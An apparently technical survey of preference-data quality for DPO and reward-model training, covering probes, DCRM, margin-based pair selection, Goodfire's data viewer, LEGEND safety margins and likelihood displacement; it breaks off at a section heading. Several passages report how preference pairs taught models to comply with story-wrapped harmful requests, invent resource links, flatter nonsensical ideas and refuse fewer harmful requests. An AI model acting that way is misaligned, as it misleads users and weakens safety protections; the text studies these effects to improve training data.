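*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports most of these controls for one set of probes. The data are correct and incorrect answers to questions, but the controls would work the same way on preference pairs.

Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones. Both versions used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe used to distinguish the two versions' activations.

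| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Models before fine-tuning | 0.72–0.84 |
| Fine-tuned models | 0.9997–1.000 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.495–0.500 |
| Length alone | 0.487–0.522 |
| Lexical diversity alone | 0.577–0.591 |
| Matched lengths | Fell by at most 0.003 |
| Split by question | Fell by at most 0.019 |
| Questions from another dataset | 0.913–1.000 |
| Two versions fine-tuned on unrelated data | 0.99–1.00 |
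| Reworded questions | 0.52–0.59 |

The probe passed every check on length, labels and repeated questions, and it transferred almost perfectly to another dataset in four of the five models. But a probe could also tell apart two versions of a model whose training data had nothing to do with correct and incorrect answers, because LoRA training itself changes the activations in a detectable way. Transfer to other questions doesn't rule out that the probe detects these changes rather than better answers, because the activations still came from the same two versions of each model.

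Zolfaghari argues that the mark left by LoRA training is mostly separate from the difference between correct and incorrect answers, because the directions representing them have an average cosine similarity below 0.05. But removing the LoRA direction raised the probe's log loss by 4% to 23%, so the two probably overlap somewhat.

The near-chance result on reworded questions suggests that the probe depended on exact phrasing. Oddly, though, the probe still worked when the subject changed but not when the wording did. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, and the adapters for the rewording test may have been trained with different settings, which could explain part of the drop.

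Ordinary preference probes avoid the LoRA problem because the same model embeds both responses. The closest comparison is therefore the row for models before fine-tuning, where the figures of 0.72 to 0.84 are far from perfect.

### DCRM sets quality against total difference

Controls test whether a shortcut explains a probe's accuracy. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, instead try to measure how much of the difference between two responses is useful. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

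DCRM = [σ(r) − ½] / (e + p + 1).

Here r is the reward margin, which represents the differences a developer wants the model to learn, while e and p represent the total difference. The edit distance e is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the rejected response into the chosen one. The probability gap is p = |log π₀(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x)|, where π₀ is the reference model. The 1 prevents division by zero.

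A high DCRM means a large reward margin between two otherwise similar responses. If the reward margin r is 0.03 and the distances e and p are 400 and 100, DCRM is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing both distances by four makes DCRM about four times as large. The same pairs can also have a different DCRM for another model, because p depends on the model the developer is about to train.

Huang and Goyal compared three ways of building a dataset from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In same-source data, one model writes five responses, and a reward model called ArmoRM picks the best and the worst. In mixed-source data, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B write one response each, and ArmoRM picks the better one. Fixed-source data uses the same responses as mixed-source data, but Gemma's is always the chosen one.

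They trained three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with DPO. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat are below, with DCRM multiplied by 100,000. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's, with a correction for length. The win rate before training was 12.6%. The accuracy of guessing by author follows from how they built each dataset.

| Training data | Guessing by author | e | p | r | DCRM | Win rate |
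|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source: Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50% | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Same source: Gemma | 50% | 370 | 92 | 0.017 | 2.87 | 15.9% |
| Same source: Mistral | 50% | 526 | 159 | 0.021 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| Mixed source | About 70% | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| Fixed source | 100% | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

In these rows, the win rate falls as DCRM falls. Across all the trained models, the correlation between DCRM and the improvement on AlpacaEval was 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation in results. That was somewhat stronger than the correlation for the reward margin alone (0.43), the edit distance (−0.51) or the probability gap (−0.55). The correlation with DCRM was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations. None of the three benchmarks measures resistance to jailbreaks.

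DCRM can also help choose pairs. Huang and Goyal took the pair with the highest score from a pool of responses to each prompt. With mixed-source data, this raised the win rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 20.0% to 24.5%. Picking by reward margin alone from the same kind of pool reached only 21.7%, so having more responses to choose from probably doesn't explain most of the gain. For Llama-2-7B trained on its own responses, the gain was negligible. Choosing the closest pairs regardless of reward did much worse, at 14.8% instead of 22.4%, presumably because it also removed the differences in quality.

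The fixed-source data show the effect of author leakage. After training on them, Llama-2-7B used more emojis and bold text. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emoji tokens, and the same kinds of tokens were more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's. Training on the fixed-source data lowered the model's Arena-Hard win rate from 8.9% to 6.7%, while training on the mixed-source data raised it to 10.6%. Both datasets contained the same texts, so the labels must explain the gap. But always choosing Gemma's response also reversed about 30% of ArmoRM's labels, so part of the harm may have come from worse labels rather than from a consistent author.

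DCRM doesn't reliably detect this kind of leakage. Another fixed-source dataset, which paired Gemma with Llama-3-8B, had a DCRM of 2.08, higher than the same-source Mistral data, but Llama-2-7B reached a lower win rate with it than with the Mistral data (14.0% against 15.5%). The formula uses only the size of the differences, so a small difference that goes with the label in every pair barely affects the score.

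DCRM has two other weaknesses. Neither distance adjusts for length, so if two pairs have the same reward margin and differ in the same proportion of their tokens, the shorter pair gets the higher score. The reward margin can also contain shortcuts. For example, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on.

### Breaking preferences into readable features

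A single score can't show what the differences are, so Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference vectors of seven datasets. This is a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a fixed list. The list had 32 features for each dataset, and about four were active in each pair. A language model compared pairs in which a feature was strong and described the feature in words. Movva and colleagues then estimated each feature's effect on the label, holding the difference in length between the two answers constant.

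These short lists kept much of the information about the labels. Their average AUROC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Some features were stylistic, such as headings, lists and bold text, which raised a response's chance of winning on LMArena by 19 percentage points. Refusals had the largest effect there. They lowered the chance of winning by 31 points, often when the other response contained unsafe content.

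So a probe can predict preferences accurately, without relying on the author's style, and still favour less safe answers. A reward model trained on LMArena picked the right response on only 8.9% of the safety questions in *RewardBench 2*, where guessing would score 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%.

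Lee and colleagues had a judge model rate maths solutions on five features chosen in advance: factuality, overall strategy, logical flow between steps, accuracy of calculation and freedom from irrelevant material. When the model that wrote the chosen answers grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters and the model that wrote the rejected ones stayed the same, the average gap in logical flow rose from 0.96 to 2.0 on a five-point scale, and the other four gaps also grew. According to the judge, then, the larger model's answers differed in more than surface style. The correctness of the final answer mattered little, since training improved the model's maths score even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right.

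### Goodfire's viewer

The interpretability company Goodfire has built a viewer for finding readable differences in a preference dataset before training. Its main example is Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 pairs used to train Olmo 3. The method, described in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), runs the pairs through a version of Llama-3.1-8B that has been trained to follow instructions but has not yet gone through DPO. A sparse autoencoder then extracts features from one layer, and features that tend to be active together are grouped, such as those for religious texts.

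The method next sorts the pairs into topics by adding up each feature group's activity in both responses. This step ignores which response is the chosen one, so the labels can't influence the topics. For each pair and feature group, it then computes a score u, the share of the group's features active in the chosen response minus the share active in the rejected one. The main result for a topic and a feature group is

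Δ = (average u within the topic) − (average u in all other pairs).

If u averages 0.30 in one topic and 0.05 elsewhere, Δ is 0.25, which means the labels favour those features unusually strongly in that topic. Subtracting the outside average removes dataset-wide effects, such as longer chosen responses. It would also remove a habit that the chosen author shows equally in every topic, so a small Δ doesn't rule out a global shortcut.

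The viewer checks whether a result is stable by splitting the dataset into two halves and computing Δ in each. A tick means that Δ has the same sign in both. This test is lenient, because two halves of pure noise would agree half the time, so the default settings also require a minimum number of pairs. Even a very stable difference may reflect style rather than quality, since an author's habits appear in both halves.

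A better test is whether the differences predict what a model learns. Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The feature groups predicted how much each feature changed with an R² of 0.9. A second version, which groups pairs by features of the prompt, reached 0.58, perhaps because many of those groups make up only about 0.1% of the data. The comparison used prompts from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show how well the predictions hold for unfamiliar prompts.

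Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes some of the groups of preference pairs found with the viewer. In one group, the prompt places a harmful request inside a story, the chosen response goes along with it, and the rejected one refuses. Another group rewards links to resources on sensitive topics, and the trained model then produced links that were almost always invented. A third rewards flattering replies to nonsensical ideas about physics. General sycophancy tests had barely detected the resulting change in the model. Goodfire has also used probes to trace a harmful behaviour to individual pairs.

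Goodfire could check these findings because Ai2, the institute that made Dolci, publishes the responses and the intermediate versions of its models. After DPO, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests, as the story pairs suggested they might. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so at least part of the change was a general drop in refusals.

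## Are pairs with large or small margins better for training?

Preference datasets often contain more pairs than a model needs, and some of their labels are wrong. Several research groups have tried to select the most useful pairs by margin, but they disagree about which to keep. A large margin suggests that the label is right, because the chosen response looks clearly better, while a small margin suggests that the model still has something to learn from the pair.

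Some of these studies use reward margins and others use implicit margins. Implicit margins are zero before training, so researchers usually take them from another model that has already had preference training. A related measure, DCRM, weighs the reward margin against the total difference between the responses.

The models in these studies have at most 14 billion parameters. The main experiments measure either how helpful a trained model is in chat or how often a reward model picks the better response, and none of them test resistance to jailbreaks.

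### Large margins as a sign of clean labels

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue for training on pairs with large margins. They start with a linear reward, w·h, and assume each label depends on the true margin plus a random error. The errors make labels less predictable than the true margins imply, so training produces a weight vector w that is too short. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage.

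Suppose a pair's true margin is 2, and the error adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. Without the error, labellers would prefer the better response 88% of the time. With it, the probability is 99% in half the cases and 27% in the other half, or 63% on average. That average corresponds to a margin of 0.54, about a quarter of the true one. If the true margin is 6, the same error lowers the probability only from 99.8% to 97.6%, so 2.4% of labels are wrong, compared with about 37% at a true margin of 2.

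Because the observed margin includes the error, selecting pairs with large observed margins also tends to select errors that increase the margin. The labels of these pairs look more clear-cut than they should, which makes w longer and offsets the shrinkage, though the two effects need not cancel. If a single direction fits every selected label, training can lengthen w indefinitely, so Deng and colleagues recommend regularisation or early stopping.

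Large-margin pairs have a lower share of wrong labels, which is a simpler argument for them than shrinkage. Shrinkage is probably not the main reason to avoid small margins, because multiplying every reward by the same factor changes the gaps between responses' rewards but not their ranking.

Deng and colleagues' selection method, BeeS, combines two kinds of margin. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplies the reward margins. For the implicit margins, they train a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and compare it with its earlier version, leaving out the constant β. They limit each margin mᵢ to the range from −2 to an upper bound U, and convert it to a probability:

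pᵢ = (mᵢ + 2) / (U + 2).

The score for the pair combines these probabilities, on the assumption that the sources err independently:

P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

If U is 6, a margin of 4 becomes 0.75 and a margin of 0 becomes 0.25. Two margins of 4 give a score of 0.9, while margins of 4 and 0 give 0.5. If the margin from either source is −2 or lower, the score is 0 unless the other margin is U or higher.

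To test this, Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs at a time from three datasets, including TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows win rates in percent, with GPT-4 as the judge. A negative margin means that the reward model or the partly trained model gives a higher score to the response labelled as worse.

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
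|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest reward margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Reward margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative reward margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

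Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, and pairs with the most negative margins did much worse. Pairs chosen for the largest margins of one kind also sometimes did worse than random pairs. On TL;DR, choosing the largest implicit margins lowered the result by 16 points compared with random pairs. BeeS was the only selection method in the table that beat random selection on every dataset.

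Deng and colleagues also trained larger models on 6,000 selected pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback. Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 17.3% when trained on all the pairs and 12.3% on a random tenth. Most of the benefit came from the implicit margin, since selecting pairs by it alone gave 19.3%. The gain over using all the data was 8 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct but 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct.

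### Small margins as a sign of something left to learn

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They compute implicit margins with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO, then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins.

The argument for pairs with small margins relies on the weight σ(−m) in DPO's gradient, which lets these pairs change the model more. A label also carries the most information when the margin is zero, because uncertainty is greatest there.

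This argument has two gaps. The weight depends on the margin in the model being trained, so margins from another model matter only if they predict which pairs will be hard for the new model later in training. The argument also assumes that no margin is negative, but the method ranks pairs by signed margin, so it selects the most negative ones first. Those pairs have even larger weights, but they are also the most likely to be mislabeled.

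Even so, the method did slightly better than chance. Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on four datasets. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

| Dataset | Lowest 10% of margins | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
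| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The gains over random selection are about 1 point. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate near 18% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, and any one of these gaps could be due to chance. All four gaps are in the same direction, which is more convincing than any one of them alone.

Qi and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on the selected pairs and tested them on RewardBench. With Skywork, accuracy in the benchmark's safety category was 84.5% with the selected pairs, 77.8% with random ones and 80.1% with the full dataset. With the other three datasets, too, safety accuracy was higher with the selected pairs than with all the pairs. The reward models therefore got better at recognising safe responses, but this test doesn't measure whether a language model refuses adversarial prompts. On reasoning questions, accuracy with Skywork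 fell from 83.5% with all the pairs to 61.4% with the selected ones, though it was also only 63.4% with a random tenth.

Chengqian Gao and colleagues had argued in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) that some pairs are too difficult for a given model and lower its performance in chat. Their method, Selective DPO, leaves these pairs out. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, however, Selective DPO matched or trailed random selection in length-controlled win rate on all four datasets.

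### Why the results conflict

Deng and colleagues trained on the roughly 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the largest implicit margins, and Qi and colleagues trained on a similar number with the smallest. Both selections beat random selection. Qi and colleagues' pairs are the lowest tenth, so if the scoring model prefers the rejected response in more than a tenth of all pairs, theirs all have negative margins. Training on pairs like these gave very poor results in Deng and colleagues' experiments, which makes the two results hard to reconcile.

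Differences between the scoring models may explain part of the conflict. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on a random sample of the same dataset it scored, so a strongly negative margin marked a pair that contradicted the others. Qi and colleagues trained theirs on different preference data, so a low margin could also mean that the new dataset reflects a preference the scoring model never learned, which would make the pair useful. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by scoring the same pairs with both models and training the same model on the results.

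For now, the evidence for large margins is stronger. Selecting pairs only for their large implicit margins raised the win rates of both Llama-3-8B models by about 7 points over random UltraFeedback pairs, while selecting the lowest margins gained about 1 point in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

The word "difficult" also covers two problems. A model may struggle to learn a correct label, or it may easily learn a wrong one. Deng and colleagues found that training loss fell about as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, although the resulting models were much worse. The negative pairs were evidently easy to learn, so a low training loss can't show that the labels were good.

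### How often do reward models disagree with labels?

Selecting by reward margin works only if the reward model is reliable. In *LEGEND*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters on two safety datasets and tested them on new pairs from the same datasets. The models' rankings contradicted 27% to 31% of the labels on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 31% to 46% on Safe-RLHF. Random guessing would contradict about 50%.

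These figures don't show whether the label or the model was wrong. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, training on the pairs whose labels the reward model most strongly opposed lowered the UltraFeedback win rate by 57 points compared with training on random pairs, so the reward model was probably right about most of them. On HH-RLHF, the drop was only 15 points, but training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins lowered the win rate by 52 points. This suggests that the partly trained model was better than the reward model at finding bad labels in that dataset.

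Deng and colleagues also found little correlation between reward margins and implicit margins on any dataset they checked. Some pairs had large positive implicit margins and strongly negative reward margins. Implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other, but both models came from the Llama 3.2 family and may make the same mistakes.

Margins can also differ between reward models. Deng and colleagues generated several responses to each prompt and paired the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Many of these pairs were ambiguous when scored by another reward model with similar benchmark accuracy. A large margin from one model is therefore weaker evidence of a clean label than it appears, especially if that model was also used to choose the pair.

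### Comparing the current margin with a target

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, try to reconcile the two approaches. In the solution that DPO is based on, a fully trained model's implicit margin equals the reward margin. The reward margin can therefore serve as a target, and the gap between it and the model's current implicit margin shows how much the model could still learn from the pair.

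The simplest version subtracts the current margin from the target, but it gives the highest scores to pairs on which the reward model and the language model strongly disagree. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. The difference is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the method would have favoured a mislabelled pair.

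They therefore take the absolute value of each margin before subtracting:

alignment potential = |reward margin| − |model's margin|.

The last row of the table is their example, and the others are made up.

| Reward margin | Model's margin | Alignment potential | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Clear label, not yet learned |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Clear label, already learned |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Little to learn |
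| 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 | Strong disagreement |

Because it uses absolute values, the formula doesn't distinguish a mistaken label from a mistaken model. If a model strongly prefers a harmful response and the label correctly marks a refusal as better, the pair gets a low score. A safety dataset may need such pairs, so a good result on helpfulness data might not carry over to safety data.

The metric also departs from the theory behind it. Since the implicit margin is zero before training, Huang and colleagues replace it with β times the difference in average log-probability per token, which is the margin used by SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. A developer also has to choose β, which determines how much weight each of the two approaches gets. With a very small β, the metric ranks pairs with the largest reward margins highest, and with a very large β, it favors those with the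 smallest model margins.

The metric worked better than either margin alone in experiments by Huang and colleagues. They trained models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, mostly with SimPO, on the 40% of pairs that the metric ranked highest in each of two datasets. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 6.2 points, and win rates on Arena-Hard by 4.7 and 7.1 points.

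The advantage was smaller when they used the metric to choose newly generated data for DPO. With 10,000 selected pairs added to its training data, the Llama model reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.8%, compared with 42.7% for 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. With SimPO the rates were 43.8% and 35.8%, so the metric's value may depend on the training method.

### Does a pair's value depend on the model?

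A margin is only an indirect guide to what a pair will do to a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate the effect more directly with an influence function. Let g be the gradient of the loss on one pair, and G the average gradient on a validation set of other pairs. A small training step on the pair moves the model in the direction −g, and the validation loss changes by roughly

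−(step size) × G·g.

A positive G·g means the step should help on the validation pairs. The full influence function also accounts for the curvature of the loss, but Zhang and colleagues leave that out because it requires too much computation for large models.

This formula shows the weakness in the argument for small margins. A pair with a low implicit margin has a large weight, which makes g long, but a longer g does more harm if it points away from G. Zhang and colleagues found that after a short period of training, influence rose with the implicit margin, with a correlation of 0.67 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The pairs with larger margins agreed better with the validation set, which apparently more than made up for their smaller weights.

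Choosing the pairs with the highest influence also failed. Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training two small models on each. Only the medium-influence group steadily lowered the loss on test pairs. The low-influence group raised it, and the high-influence group lowered it at first but then raised it, even though the average implicit margin on the test pairs kept growing.

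The average margin can grow while the loss gets worse when a few pairs account for the gain. If two pairs each have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If one margin rises to 5 and the other falls to −1, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss doubles too, to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues conclude that high-influence pairs make the model overfit, so their truncated influence function keeps only pairs whose influence is in a middle range.

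Computing influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one high-end processor with the 1-billion-parameter model. A faster method, LossDiff-IRM, took five minutes. It keeps pairs in the middle range on two measures: the implicit margin after brief training, and how much lower the pair's loss is under a copy of the model trained on the validation set.

The next table gives AlpacaEval win rates, in percent, against each model before preference training. The random, GPT-4, reward model and LossDiff-IRM selections each kept 64% of the data.

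| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random selection | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Selected by GPT-4 scores | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| Selected by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| Selected by alignment potential | 80.9 | 71.1 |
| Selected by LossDiff-IRM | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Pairs that LossDiff-IRM dropped | 61.2 | 58.3 |

LossDiff-IRM clearly beat alignment potential on Llama, but the two were nearly equal on Qwen. Even the dropped pairs improved both models on this benchmark, so most were probably less useful rather than harmful. Zhang and colleagues had to tune the boundaries of the middle range, so it is hard to know in advance which values count as medium.

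They also conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. Their selections overlapped more between models of the same family than between families, and GPT-4's selection helped Llama but not Qwen. This is good evidence that the best subset depends on the model, but other results suggest that useful selections can transfer between models. Deng and colleagues' method, which takes its implicit margins from a small Llama model, also improved Mistral and Qwen models. When Qi and colleagues computed margins with models from three series, reward models trained on the resulting subsets had overall accuracies of 74.9% to 75.9%.

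These findings are compatible if many pairs are bad for training almost any model, perhaps because their labels are wrong, while the value of the rest depends on what a particular model has already learned. A developer could then use any reasonable model to remove the worst pairs, but would need the model being trained to choose among the rest.

### The quality of the chosen response

A margin is only the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. If a reward model scores one pair 9 and 6 and another 5 and 2, both have a margin of 3, though the first pair's chosen response is much better than the second's. Selecting pairs with large margins tends to favour both good chosen responses and bad rejected ones, so it is unclear which of them helps training.

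Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the rejected response's. In one set of experiments, they kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one and paired it with rejected responses of varying quality. Higher-quality chosen responses consistently improved the trained models on a range of tasks, while the quality of the rejected responses had a limited effect. Like the margin studies, the paper used a reward model's scores as a proxy for quality.

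Pan and colleagues also show that DPO comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses when the rejected responses are on-policy. The first training step shows why. Every pair has the same weight then, so the average gradient depends on the average of ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x). If the model itself generates the rejected responses, the average of the second term is

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

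The sum covers all possible responses, whose probabilities always add up to 1. Only the term for the chosen responses remains, which is the one used in ordinary fine-tuning. Later in training, the weights differ between pairs, so the match is only approximate.

This result seems to contradict the idea behind part of the Olmo 3 data, that the gap between two responses matters more than the quality of either. It also seems hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' finding that training on pairs with wrong chosen answers can improve a model's maths. One possible explanation is that a model can learn by imitating chosen responses that are better than its own, but has to learn from the contrast between the two responses when the chosen ones are no better. The importance of the margin would then depend on how good the model is compared with its data.

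### The number of pairs matters too

The best margin may also depend on how many labelled pairs a developer has. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies pairs made by generating N responses to a prompt and choosing the best. The rejected response is either the worst of the others or a random one of them.

A larger N widens the margins. Suppose that the rejected response is an independent random draw and that each possible response is rare. If one response beats a share F of all responses and another beats a share F′, the reward margin that best fits the data is about

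(N − 1) · log(F/F′).

The margin between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles is 0.59 when N is 2 and 8.8 when N is 16. A wider margin makes a small error in the trained reward model less likely to reverse the ranking.

But a larger N also narrows the range of comparisons. Half of the chosen responses come from the top 29% of all responses when N is 2, and from the top 4% when N is 16. The reward model is then trained on few comparisons between mediocre responses, so it may rank such responses badly.

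Pukdee and colleagues tested this with UltraFeedback prompts by training a linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter model, which is essentially the difference probe described earlier. With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. With many pairs, this advantage disappeared, and 8,192 pairs with N = 2 worked as well as 2,048 pairs with N = 16 while requiring half as many generated responses. In a synthetic dataset with more than 100,000 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points.

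So large margins make the most sense when labels are scarce. But the number of labels can't explain why Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues got conflicting results on UltraFeedback, because both groups trained on about the same number of pairs.

For safety data, how high the responses scored also mattered. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Pukdee and colleagues varied how often low-scoring and high-scoring responses appeared among the candidates. Including more low-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. They suggest that the important comparison in safety is between harmful and acceptable responses, so a dataset needs enough flawed responses near that boundary. Generally favoring pairs with the best chosen responses could leave too few of them.

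### Margins along a safety direction

Most reward margins combine safety with helpfulness, style and anything else the reward model has learned. Feng and colleagues' method, LEGEND, measures only the difference in safety between two responses. It uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that has learned to follow instructions but has not learned to refuse harmful ones.

Feng and colleagues have the model generate harmful answers to prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and pair each answer with a refusal based on a template such as "I cannot answer that". They subtract the embedding of each harmful answer from that of its refusal, average the differences and scale the average to length 1. The resulting vector v is the safety direction. The safety margin of any preference pair with difference vector Δ is Δ·v.

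Feng and colleagues don't use these margins to discard pairs. They sort the pairs into ten equal groups, give each group a value μ from 0.1 to 1, and subtract it inside the reward model's loss:

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − μ).

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. When μ is large, the reward model has to score the two responses further apart to reach the same loss. If it scores them equally, a pair with μ = 1 has a weight of 0.73 in the gradient, compared with 0.52 for a pair with μ = 0.1. Once the chosen response scores 2 higher, the weights are 0.27 and 0.13. Pairs with a clear safety difference therefore keep influencing training for longer.

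The table shows how accurately the reward models picked the response labelled as safer, in percent.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF harmlessness, no margins | With LEGEND | Safe-RLHF, no margins | With LEGEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 69.3 | 72.9 | 53.6 | 53.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 70.9 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 72.8 | 74.4 | 58.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 72.7 | 73.7 | 68.8 | 70.9 |

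Accuracy rose in all eight cases, by just over 2 points on average. The test sets contain only 662 and 1,000 pairs, so the individual gains are uncertain, but the overall improvement was statistically significant. Averaging the margins of three trained reward models worked about as well but took up to twelve times as long.

Feng and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 256 responses from a 6-billion-parameter language model. When there were 128 or 256 candidates, GPT-4 generally preferred the responses chosen using LEGEND, and win rates were 7 to 14 points higher than for the reward models trained without margins. This test used 100 ordinary safety prompts and didn't train the language model. It measures harmlessness but not how a trained model responds to an attacker.

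With fewer candidates, LEGEND sometimes lost because its reward model selected harmless but irrelevant responses. This may be partly because Feng and colleagues used only stock refusals as safe examples when they built the safety direction, v. As a result, v may represent the difference between refusing and complying better than the difference between safe and unsafe advice. A careful answer to a sensitive medical question could then get a lower safety score than an unnecessary refusal.

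The choice of embedding model also matters. When Feng and colleagues replaced theirs with a 13-billion-parameter version, accuracy on Safe-RLHF fell for all four reward models, by 4.7 points for Pythia-2.8B. The larger model's safety margins were closer together, so it was worse at distinguishing clear cases from close ones.

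## What happens when the two responses are too similar?

Pairs with very similar responses can waste training time and can also cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely even as the loss improves. This matters for safety because the model then gives some other response more often. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traced the effect to pairs whose responses have similar embeddings. Training on such pairs made two models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Later work has found the same effect in other kinds of training, but researchers disagree about its cause and the best remedy.

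### How both probabilities can fall

Suppose a model gives the chosen response a probability of 10% and the rejected one 5%, and training lowers them to 4% and 0.1%. The chosen response has gone from twice as likely as the rejected one to 40 times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. But 10.9 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

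Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training pairs, responses with many tokens, or the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. To test whether any of these were necessary, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They briefly fine-tuned each model on such prompts, then ran DPO on one of them for 100 steps, in up to ten runs with different prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the runs.

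| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Answers with another meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | None |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In the other rows, the two answers had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to answers with a different or opposite meaning. Displacement also occurred in models trained without the earlier fine-tuning, so it can happen without any of the causes proposed in older explanations.

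The shift to an opposite answer was often brief, though, and further training mostly reversed it. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability was on variants of "no" with a space in front. In Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the chosen tokens "No" and "Sure" ended up much more likely than at the start. Stopping training at the wrong moment could still have left a model that answered "Yes".

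### Why the probability can go to an opposite answer

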